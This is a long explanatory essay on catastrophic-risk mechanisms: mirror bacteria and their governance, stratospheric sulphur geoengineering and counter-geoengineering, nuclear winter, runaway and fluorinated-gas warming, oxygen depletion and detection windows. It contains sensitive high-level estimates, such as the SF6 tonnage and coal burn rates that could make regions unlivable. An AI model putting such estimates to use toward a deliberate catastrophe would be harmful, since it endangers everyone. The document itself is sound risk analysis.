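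In laboratory work, mirror proteins resist being cut up by enzymes and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Nobody has tested a whole mirror cell, so its effect on the immune system has to be inferred. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, draw on two kinds of inherited disorder, one that disables a broad set of immune alarm signals and one that disables the display of protein fragments to immune cells. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more defences than either disorder removes. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and mirror bacteria that did so could cause harm by multiplying, even without toxins.

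Other evidence is more reassuring. Immune cells can swallow even latex beads, and the reactive chemicals they use to kill microbes should damage mirror cells too. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of a right-handed amino acid, and that an experimental vaccine made from this material produced useful antibodies. They conclude that mammals would have some defence, though not one to rely on for survival. Nobody knows whether these defences work side by side, so that those still functioning could partly compensate for the rest, or whether each depends on the one before, so that a single failure could disable them all.

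We can be more confident about viruses. Phages are the most common cause of death among bacteria, but they could not multiply inside a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Single-celled predators are harder to predict. They would probably struggle to digest mirror cells, but Andrew Ellington, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), thought some existing species could at least begin to eat them.

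### Food, growth and spread

Cooper and Sweere think a mirror bacterium would grow slowly outside the laboratory rather than starve, even though most sugars and proteins in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The ordinary gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on several nutrients that have no handedness, at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre, and soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain enough of them. Mirror bacteria that get their carbon from carbon dioxide would hardly face the problem. The first mirror cells would probably be fragile, but their descendants could evolve a broader diet.

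A slow-growing population can still expand if it loses few cells. Suppose an ordinary population is steady, gaining and losing cells at a rate of 1 per cell per day. A mirror version divides at a fraction *s* of the normal rate because food is short, but it escapes a fraction *f* of the normal deaths because predators and viruses cannot harm it. Its growth rate is

*s* − (1 − *f*)

If predators and viruses cause 60% of deaths, the mirror version spreads as long as it divides at more than 40% of the normal rate. At 50%, its population doubles about once a week, whereas at 30% it halves about once a week and dies out. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest difference in food could determine whether an escape is harmless or becomes an invasion. No mirror cells exist, so nobody has measured either fraction.

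There is less doubt that the cells could travel far, since animals, people and ocean currents could carry them as they carry other bacteria. In one experiment, researchers could still read a piece of mirror DNA after a year in pond water, while natural DNA lasted a day. The molecule is durable, but drying or heat would harm a mirror cell about as much as any other cell. Many arrivals would fail to establish a population, but each would be another chance to do so. According to slides from the National Academies workshop, *Mirror Biology & Environmental Health*, mirror microbes could also take up nutrients without returning them to the food web.

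Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. This does not establish how likely that outcome is, and one of the group, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was too little information for a definitive estimate.

### Treatment and recall

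Doctors might be able to treat some patients. Cooper and Sweere expect two families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, to keep working because they do not depend on handedness. But the immune system normally has to finish clearing an infection after antibiotics, and every patient might respond like someone with a severe immune deficiency.

Removing the bacteria from the wild looks nearly impossible. Farmers could protect small areas with antimicrobials, but they would have to keep applying them as new cells arrived. Engineered mirror phages might clear an isolated place, but elsewhere they would die back whenever the bacteria became scarce, and the surviving bacteria would recover. According to the scientists' technical report, quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks, such phages have "little realistic prospect" of averting the large and irreversible harms.

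Adamala and colleagues consider scale the main obstacle, because nobody can deploy countermeasures throughout the living world. A much richer, automated economy might do better than today's, but it would still have to find and kill cells in soils, seas and wild animals while those cells evolved. Any species that died out in the meantime would probably stay extinct. Greater industrial capacity therefore seems less useful against such an organism than against a runaway factory.

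Laboratories could make mirror bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but someone could later engineer that dependence away. Ordinary containment also fails occasionally. One study found roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. The true number is probably higher. Most such accidents don't cause an epidemic, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be permanent.

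### How soon could someone make one?

The 2024 article put mirror life at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service says that creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which it says took 13 years and nearly $3.8 billion. These estimates are compatible if the cheaper route is slower and benefits from other people's research.

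Two large obstacles remain. No one has assembled a living cell of either handedness from non-living parts, and no one has made a mirror ribosome, the complicated structure that would build a mirror cell's proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up the work, although current models predict mirror components poorly because they have little data to learn from. If AI takes over much of laboratory science, making a mirror cell could take less than the estimated minimum of ten years.

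A government or a large company could afford half a billion dollars, but a hobbyist could not. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of actors who might try.

### Is the danger overstated?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger from mirror life is probably overstated. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he argues that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror life, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks drug-resistant natural pathogens are likely to be a much greater threat.

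The disagreement about antibiotics is narrower than it looks, since Cooper and Sweere also expect some to work. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that others would bind less well. Perrin's point about immunity is more important, because a strong natural response would remove much of the danger to people and other mammals. Researchers can test this idea with mirror molecules, without making a mirror cell. But good treatment for people would not protect wild plants and animals.

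Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that nobody knows whether mirror cells would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions. Another expert dismissed the threat because no one has come close to making mirror life. That suggests there is time, but it doesn't show that a finished organism would be safe.

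Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that mirror organisms might already exist among the about 99% of microbes that do not grow in standard laboratory cultures. If so, the living world may be able to cope with them. The two scientists have no evidence for this, and they still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

Scientists also disagree about how much research to restrict. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Ting Zhu (2025) called for an effort to bridge the divided views. His laboratory at Westlake University in China is trying to build a mirror ribosome. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu says mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he and others call a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, the biochemist Sven Klussmann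 also warns against restricting research too early.

In their 2024 article, Adamala and colleagues recommend no new limits on making mirror molecules for medicine. These molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them good medicines. But they would bar attempts to create mirror bacteria, and the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Scientists disagree about whether to allow a mirror ribosome. Some want one for manufacturing drugs, while others would forbid it because it would be a step toward a living mirror cell.

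Sebastian Oehm, one of the 2024 authors, argues that regulators should not set the limit just short of the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. That seems right if a single organism could do permanent damage. Whether the limit belongs at the ribosome is a separate question, and a limit set too early would delay useful medicines.

### What institutions have decided

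Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), which is scientific advice and not government policy, experts advised ministers to distinguish mirror molecules from anything able to reproduce, because a ban on both could end beneficial research.

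The National Academies workshop, held in Washington in September 2025, was not meant to reach a consensus. Participants disagreed about the threat and wanted more evidence, as well as clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and reassess. The legal scholar Alta Charo said that UNESCO's bioethics committee had called for a precautionary international moratorium on creating mirror cells in a draft report, but could not enforce it. She also warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it would in effect be a ban.

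In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's board called for agreed "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum. Other proposals include a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on how much mirror DNA companies may make and sell. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so.

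Funding pledges and advice can stop a scientist who depends on grants, but not an actor with its own money and laboratory. The Congressional Research Service notes that a moratorium in one country could also drive researchers abroad. Kalra and colleagues expect that anyone who continues the work will doubt the danger, think they can control it, or want a weapon. The first two are mistakes, so better evidence might correct them. A weapon that could infect its owner's people and crops would appeal mainly to someone who wants to kill everyone.

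### The organisms that changed the air

Microbes have transformed the planet at least once. Cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to split water and release oxygen, evolved when the air contained almost none. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, and it probably poisoned many organisms that had lived without it. It has remained in the air ever since, and people could not have evolved without it.

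Iron, volcanic gases and decaying matter used up most of the oxygen, which took roughly another two billion years to approach its present level. Even with nothing using it up, today's plants and plankton would need some 4,000 years to make the 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen now in the air, at their current rate of about 300 billion tonnes a year. So a new organism could not quickly change how much oxygen people breathe.

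Infections can spread much faster than organisms can change the atmosphere's oxygen level. Chestnut blight took only about fifty years to spread through the American chestnut's range. Carbon dioxide levels can also change faster than oxygen levels because the air contains so little carbon dioxide. Plants and plankton turn about a tenth of it into living matter each year, and nearly all of it returns to the air when that matter burns, decays or is eaten. A lasting change in that exchange could therefore alter the climate within decades.

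## Could one actor make the climate or the air unlivable?

An actor could change the climate much faster than any microbe by putting certain materials into the air. Sulphur high in the atmosphere cools the planet, soot from burning cities could cool it far more, and greenhouse gases warm it. Burning also uses up oxygen. The danger from each depends on how much material it takes, who could supply it and how long the effect lasts.

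### Cooling with sulphur

Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate a large volcanic eruption. Aircraft would release a sulphur gas in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Droplets from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the world's average temperature by about half a degree for a year or two (Weitzman 2015, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*). The temperature recovered because the droplets sink out of the stratosphere, so aircraft would have to keep releasing the gas to maintain the cooling.

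*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a programme that by 2050 makes the planet 1 degree cooler than it would otherwise be. The programme would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. Sulphur is cheap and plentiful, but no existing aircraft can carry such heavy loads high enough over the tropics.

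Estimates of the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection vary widely. *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs* (2018) puts the average at $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years of a programme that starts small. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that such estimates tend to be optimistic, and that cooling of 2 watts per square metre could cost up to $100 billion a year. That much cooling would lower the temperature by about 1.5 degrees, so the upper figure is more than three times the 2020 estimate per degree. Even $100 billion is only about a ninth of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2023.

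An actor would have to go far beyond any of these programmes to make the planet unlivable. The climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues simulated large amounts of warming and cooling in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012). Their model climate became unstable when it lost 10 to 20 watts per square metre, because spreading ice reflects more sunlight and causes further cooling, ending in a "snowball Earth". If costs rose in proportion to the cooling, removing 10 watts per square metre would cost between about $135 billion and $500 billion a year, which a superpower could afford. The true cost would be higher, because droplets grow larger as sulphur accumulates, and each tonne then reflects less light.

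It would also take a long time. Based on Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the heat needed to warm the planet by one degree, losing 10 watts per square metre would cool it by about a third of a degree in the first year. Cooling it by five or six degrees, about as much as in the last ice age, would take some thirty years. If the flights stopped before the ice had spread far, most of the missing sunlight would return within a year or two. Harvests would fail long before the seas froze, giving everyone else a strong reason to stop the flights.

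### Who could do it, and who is preparing

Weitzman thinks any determined country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet if nobody opposed it. Horton and colleagues apply stricter criteria and count ten states that appear able to build the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Aerospace firms are unlikely to act alone because they depend so heavily on their governments. Of the ten states, only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition, and nobody can say in advance whether either could stop the other. The research summary in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise finds that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

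Other ways of putting sulphur into the stratosphere might be easier. The stratosphere begins at a lower altitude near the poles, and Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, argue that large jets already in service could reach it there. The sulphur would cool the planet less efficiently and have less effect in the tropics, but more actors could deploy it, and sooner. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, suggest that private groups might use many small balloons. If each balloon lifted 10 kilograms of sulphur, delivering a million tonnes a year would take 100 million balloons annually.

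These judgements assume today's industry. An automated economy that could build robots and steelworks within months could presumably build a few hundred aircraft too, so the list of ten would grow. But its owner would still have to keep the aircraft flying for decades while others objected, and could hardly hide them. The 2018 cost study projects about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by 4,000 a year to more than 160 a day in the fifteenth year. SRM360, an information service on sunlight reflection, lists sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes among the likely responses.

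Nobody has yet released enough sulphur to alter the climate, but private firms and governments are showing more interest. The American start-up Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its flights. A month later the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Stardust, which is developing its own reflective particles, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

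The field has also become more respectable. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers called for an end to its public funding, but in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and companies are increasingly looking for a strategic edge, while regulation lags behind. Scientists still don't know whether anyone could use the method responsibly, and Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) lists 45 research activities meant to settle that.

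### The actor who wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to let others do it. Weitzman points out that cooling the planet with sulphur creates the opposite temptation, which he calls the "free-driver" problem. Because cooling is cheap, whoever wants the most can supply it alone, and everyone else has to live with the result. If nineteen countries want half a degree of cooling, the twentieth wants three, and nobody can counteract the cooling, all twenty get three. This follows the best-shot rule, in which the largest effort sets the outcome for everyone, except that here the largest effort may do harm.

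Weitzman proposes that countries vote on how much cooling to allow. Suppose each country loses *λ* for every degree of cooling above what it wants and 1 − *λ* for every degree below. The total loss is smallest when the share of countries that still want more cooling is *λ*. If a degree too much is three times as bad as a degree too little, *λ* is 0.75, so fifteen countries out of twenty would have to approve any increase. The rule is attractive because nobody needs to share out costs. But it restrains only countries that accept the result, and a free driver is by definition willing to act without the others.

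Most free drivers would not want to make the planet unlivable, since they want cooling for their own farms and cities. They could still ruin harvests in colder countries by misjudging the dose. An actor that didn't need a livable climate could do much more damage.

### What happens when the cooling stops

Sulphur aerosols mask the warming from greenhouse gases but do not remove the gases. If they masked 2 degrees of warming and the flights suddenly stopped, the droplets would fall out of the air within a year or two, and most of the 2 degrees would return over the next decade or two. Researchers call this "termination shock". Carbon Brief's *Solar geoengineering* cites a study in which temperatures after a sudden stop changed up to four times as fast as under climate change, probably too fast for many species. CleanTechnica (2026) concludes that a programme would have to continue for a century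 or more.

Andrew Parker, who led a study of the risk, told Carbon Brief that the common claim that cooling can never stop once it has started is overstated. A programme that masked little warming would cause little shock if it stopped, and operators could phase out a larger one gradually. The droplets also take months to fall, which would give other countries time to send up their own aircraft. With many rich automated economies, keeping the layer in place would be a best-shot good, because any one of them could do it.

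A war that destroyed every fleet, or an actor that kept attacking replacements, would remove that protection. Even then, the planet would get no hotter than its greenhouse gases would have made it without the shield. Termination shock therefore mainly endangers a world that has let those gases build up while relying on the shield.

### Cancelling someone else's cooling

In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) ask whether a country could undo another's cooling without attacking its aircraft. They call this "counter-geoengineering" and describe two kinds. A country could release something that warms the planet, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas, or particles that let sunlight in and trap heat. Or it could neutralise the droplets that cause the cooling, for instance by adding a chemical that makes them clump together and fall.

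Parker and colleagues use a simple game to show how the threat might work. State A wants to cool the planet and State B does not. Each state prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| A cools, B does nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Neither acts | 2 | 3 |
| A cools, B cancels it | 1 | 2 |

If A cools the planet, B gets 2 by cancelling the cooling and 1 by leaving it in place. A can foresee that B would cancel it, which would leave A with 1 instead of the 2 it gets by doing nothing, so A holds back. Any state with a credible way to cancel the cooling would have a veto over it.

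The threat is credible only if the method costs less than the damage B expects, has tolerable side effects, and fades about as quickly as the cooling does. Nobody has such a method yet, and like the cooling itself, it might be available only to powerful states.

Parker and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. Real governments would not know each other's preferences, so each might bluff or commit itself in advance. Two of them might then keep escalating, one cooling the stratosphere while the other warmed the air below, at great risk to everyone. One state could also use its veto to block a programme that nearly all the others wanted, or to extort concessions from them. But the cooling and warming would both build up over months or years, which leaves far more time for talks than a nuclear crisis does.

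For a defector, the most important assumption is how State A ranks the outcomes. The threat deters A only if A would rather do nothing than struggle over the climate, and a reckless or omnicidal actor may not. Neutralising the droplets might still work as a physical defence against such an actor, but not as a deterrent.

### Nuclear winter

Soot cools the surface more dangerously than sulphur does. It absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot too high for rain to wash it out. Cities burning after a nuclear war would produce a lot of soot. Nine states hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, nearly 90% of them American or Russian, so a few actors already have the means to cause a nuclear winter.

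Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. In the simulation, the planet cooled by 7 to 8 degrees for several years and was still 4 degrees colder after a decade. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the resulting famine in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection*. The last column shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

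| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to last. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a small war between India and Pakistan. Most of the simulated soot stayed low, where rain would remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated district was thinly built and contained too little to burn. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found that the result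 depended on the fuel, since only intense fires lifted the soot high enough to last. This makes the estimates for small wars very uncertain. A large war would burn many more cities, some of them densely built, so a severe winter seems more likely, though the estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot may be too high.

The famine figures are also based on the assumption that countries stop trading food and don't invent new ways to produce it. Eight billion people eat about 0.8 TW of food energy. Factories that grow edible microbes and turn a fifth of their electricity into food would need about 4 TW to feed everyone, a little more than all the electricity the world now generates. An automated economy several times the size of today's could perhaps supply that if its factories survived the war.

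One large nuclear power could burn enough cities to cause a nuclear winter, even if nobody fired back. But the soot would clear within a decade or so, and in Xia and colleagues' models Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves. A nuclear winter could therefore kill most people without making the Earth permanently unlivable.

### Could greenhouse gases start a runaway?

Hansen wrote in 2009 that if people burned all the coal, oil, gas, tar sands and tar shale, a runaway greenhouse would be "a dead certainty". In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate completely and the surface heats to about 1,400 K, which nothing would survive. Venus probably went through one long ago.

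Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* why carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse. Normally a warmer surface radiates more heat until the warming stops, but once the air is thick with water vapour, only its upper layers radiate into space. Their temperature no longer depends on the surface temperature, so the planet cannot shed more than about 300 watts per square metre. If it absorbs more than that, it keeps warming.

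The Earth absorbs about 240 watts. Adding carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but it doesn't increase the sunlight coming in, so it cannot push the planet over the limit. To reach even the lowest estimate of the limit, 285 watts, the planet would have to reflect 16% of sunlight instead of 30%. Turning all land into dark ocean would supply only 5 of the 45 extra watts, and removing every low cloud another 25. (Heat from machines does count towards the limit, and 45 watts per square metre is about 23,000 TW.)

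Later studies mostly support this conclusion. Hansen and colleagues themselves concluded in 2012 that no plausible human release of greenhouse gases could cause a true runaway. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) used a three-dimensional model and found that a runaway would require about 10% more sunlight than the Earth gets now, a higher threshold than earlier models had suggested. Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues reached a less comforting result in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (2013). They calculated that an atmosphere full of steam would absorb 294 watts of sunlight per square meter but emit only 282 as heat, so a steam-covered Earth could stay that way under today's Sun. They still thought human emissions were probably too small to cause this.

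Goldblatt and Watson are less confident about ruling out a "moist greenhouse", a stable but far hotter climate in which water vapour makes up much of the air. They cite a calculation that it would take more than 10,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with about 430 now. *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016) found a much lower threshold, about 1,500 ppm, on a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. Above that threshold, the seas warmed to more than 57°C, and over some range of concentrations, reducing the carbon dioxide did not cool them again. The real Earth is probably more stable. About 50 million years ago, its air seems to have held well over 1,000 ppm, and the climate was very hot, but the seas stayed far below 57°C.

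The studies of carbon dioxide do not rule out a runaway caused by some other gas. Much of the Earth's heat escapes at wavelengths between 8 and 12 micrometres, which water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb only weakly. Goldblatt and Watson point out that a gas that absorbed strongly there might lower the limit itself, and that nobody had investigated this. Some industrial gases absorb at these wavelengths, including sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), which insulates electrical equipment. It seems unlikely that anyone could release enough to start a runaway.

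### Heat that makes large regions unlivable

Much less warming would be enough to kill people. The body cools itself by sweating, which stops working when the air is so hot and humid that a wet surface can't cool below 35°C. In those conditions, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die after several hours. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) estimates that some places would begin to reach this point after about 7 degrees of global warming. At 11 or 12 degrees, the affected area would include the places where most people live today.

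The world probably has enough coal to bring the climate or the air close to unlivable. Freitas lists 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon in coal, including undiscovered deposits. If half the carbon dioxide from burning it stayed in the air, the concentration would reach roughly 2,800 to 5,100 ppm. Climate models give about 3 degrees of warming for each doubling, so the planet would warm by a further 8 to 11 degrees. Even if all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, the concentration would remain just under 10,000 ppm.

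A defector with 1% of the world's industry, running on coal and doubling every year, would emit enough in about 13 years to double today's concentration of carbon dioxide. Its emissions by year 15 would eventually cause about 7 degrees of warming. But in year 13 it would be burning coal over 200 times as fast as the world mines it now. The largest deposits lie under a few big countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Australia and India, so most defectors would need coal that belongs to others, though a superpower could use its own.

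The damage would last a long time. Weitzman cites calculations that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the carbon dioxide people had added would still be in the air after a century, and 40% after a thousand years. Machines could remove the carbon dioxide sooner. If capturing and storing a tonne took 7 gigajoules, removing 1,000 ppm would take about 1,700 TW-years of energy, or 85 years of the world's present energy use. An economy with 200 TW of clean power to spare could do it in under nine years. A rich automated world could reverse this kind of warming, but it could not bring back extinct species.

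Warming from fluorinated gases would be harder to reverse. SF₆ stays in the air for over 3,000 years, and Parker and colleagues reject it for counter-geoengineering because it would act more like an irreversible "doomsday device". Each part per billion of SF₆ in the atmosphere weighs about 26 million tonnes and traps 0.57 watts per square metre. At that rate, 6 degrees of warming would take about 350 million tonnes, or somewhat more because each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before. That much SF₆ contains about as much fluorine as the world's fluorspar mines would produce in sixty years at their current rate. By comparison, the illegal CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s were only thousands of tonnes a year.

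No actor today could make 350 million tonnes of the gas, but an industry that doubled every year might be able to within a decade or two. Removing the gas would be very difficult, because it would be about 30,000 times more dilute than carbon dioxide is now. The other economies could offset the warming with sulphur, but they would have to continue for thousands of years, and stopping would cause a termination shock, in which the suppressed warming returns quickly.

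### Would people run out of air?

In Critch's story of the production web, people die partly because industry uses up the oxygen. Burning a kilogram of carbon takes 2.7 kg of oxygen, and more if the fuel also contains hydrogen, as oil and methane do. Freitas's estimates of the world's carbon show how much of the air's 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen each carbon source could use up if burned.

| Burned completely | Carbon (trillion tonnes) | Share of the air's oxygen |
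|---|---|---|
| All living matter | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| All petroleum | 0.1 to 0.3 | about 0.1% or less |
| All coal | 10 to 20 | 2.4 to 4.8% |
| All methane in and under the sea floor | 10 to 20 | 5 to 10% |

Burning all the coal would reduce the available oxygen about as much as climbing 400 metres. Burning everything in the table would use up to 15% of the oxygen, and breathing would feel as it does today at 1,300 metres, which is lower than Denver. Some people live permanently at 5,000 metres, with little more than half the oxygen available at sea level.

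Carbon dioxide would become a problem before the loss of oxygen did. Burning carbon produces one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses. If people somehow burned enough coal to use up half the oxygen, carbon dioxide would make up about a tenth of the air until the sea absorbed some of it. Breathing air like that knocks people unconscious within minutes. Burning that much coal in ten years would also release heat at more than 20,000 TW. Ordinary sedimentary rock contains enough scattered carbon to consume all the oxygen, but usually at less than 1% by weight, so hardly anyone would have a reason to dig it up and burn it.

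People on land therefore have no good reason to fear suffocation. Fish are at greater risk, because the sea holds less than 1% as much oxygen as the air, and warm water holds less oxygen than cold water.

### How the mechanisms rank

The table gives most weight to whether one actor could cause the damage, then to how many people it would threaten and how long it would last.

| Mechanism | Could one actor do it? | Would it threaten everyone? | How long would it last? |
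|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Yes, a few states could do it now | Billions of people, but probably not all | About a decade |
| Carbon dioxide from coal | Only with a vast industry and much of the world's coal | Most people's homes, but not the coldest regions | Thousands of years, unless machines remove it |
| Fluorinated gases | Only with a fluorine industry far larger than today's | The same as for carbon dioxide | Thousands of years, and hard to remove |
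| Too much sulphur cooling | A superpower, if others let it continue for decades | Billions through famine, and everyone if ice took over | A year or two, unless ice had spread |
| Termination shock | Only if the world already relied on cooling | No | The warming returns in a decade or two and then stays |
| Runaway greenhouse | Probably not with greenhouse gases | Yes | Permanently |
| Loss of oxygen | No | No | Thousands of years |

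No threat in the table is at once within one actor's reach today, deadly to everyone and permanent. The ranking could change if automated industry grows as fast as Binder expects. Fluorinated gases would then move towards the top, because it takes far less of them than of carbon dioxide to heat the planet, and the other economies would find them much harder to remove. Nuclear winter might move down if those economies could make food without sunlight.

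## Could the other actors detect and stop the damage in time?

Every process that could make the planet unlivable takes time, whether years for an industry or hours for airborne replicators. The other actors can respond only from when they detect the process until the damage becomes irreversible. Several years would give them time to inspect, negotiate and develop new kinds of machine, but if they had only a few hours, they would need to have a defence ready.

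### Doubling times and sensors

Suppose a process grows exponentially and doubles in a time *D*. It does irreversible damage when it reaches a level *H*, and defenders first notice it at a fraction *f* of that level. To grow from *fH* to *H*, it must multiply by 1/*f*, which takes log₂(1/*f*) doublings. The response window *W* is therefore

*W* = *D* × log₂(1/*f*)

If defenders notice the process at 1% of the harmful level, it must double about 6.6 more times to reach that level. An industry that doubles every year would give them about 6.6 years to respond. Freitas's grey dust, hypothetical machines that darken the sky, would double every 32 minutes and give them about three and a half hours.

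| Doubling time | Noticed at 10% | Noticed at 1% | Noticed at 0.1% | Noticed at one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 3.3 weeks | 6.6 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 32 minutes | 1.8 hours | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 10.6 hours |

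The length of the window depends much more on the doubling time than on how sensitive the sensors are. Sensors become 100,000 times as sensitive between the first column of windows and the last, but the window grows only sixfold, because each tenfold improvement lengthens it by 3.3 doublings. Halving the doubling time halves the window, however good the sensors are.

Defenders also need time to find the source, agree on a response and carry it out. If all this takes a time *r*, they must notice the process by the time it reaches the fraction

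*f* = 2^(−*r*/*D*)

If a response takes one year, defenders facing an industry that doubles every year can wait until it is halfway to the harmful level. If the process doubles every month, they must notice it at 1/4,096 of that level, and if it doubles every week, at one part in 4.5 quadrillion. At the weekly rate, if a billion tonnes of some bacterium would do irreversible harm, they would have to find the outbreak while it weighed about a fifth of a gram.

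*H* is the level at which the damage becomes unavoidable, and that may happen well before anyone feels it. Because the oceans delay warming, defenders would get earlier warning from monitoring an industry's power stations than from measuring temperature. A defector with 1% of the world's industry starts out using about a hundred-thousandth of the 20,000 TW that would warm the planet by 10 degrees. It needs 17 years to reach that level, and its plants are visible from the start, so the others would have nearly all of that time to stop it.

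The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. If an infestation instead spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of time, so it reaches 1% of its final area after a tenth of the total time. Chestnut blight took fifty years to spread, so by that rule foresters would have had 45 years left once the fungus had covered 1% of its final range. They knew about the blight almost from the beginning but still lost the trees, because they had no way to kill the fungus across whole forests.

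### A banned gas

The best real test of whether the world can catch a hidden polluter involves CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Its chlorine destroys the stratospheric ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to stop producing such gases by 2010, and governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Old foams and cooling machines still leak it, but scientists expected the leaks to dwindle and the amount in the air to fall faster each year.

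It fell more slowly instead. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the concentration dropped by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012.

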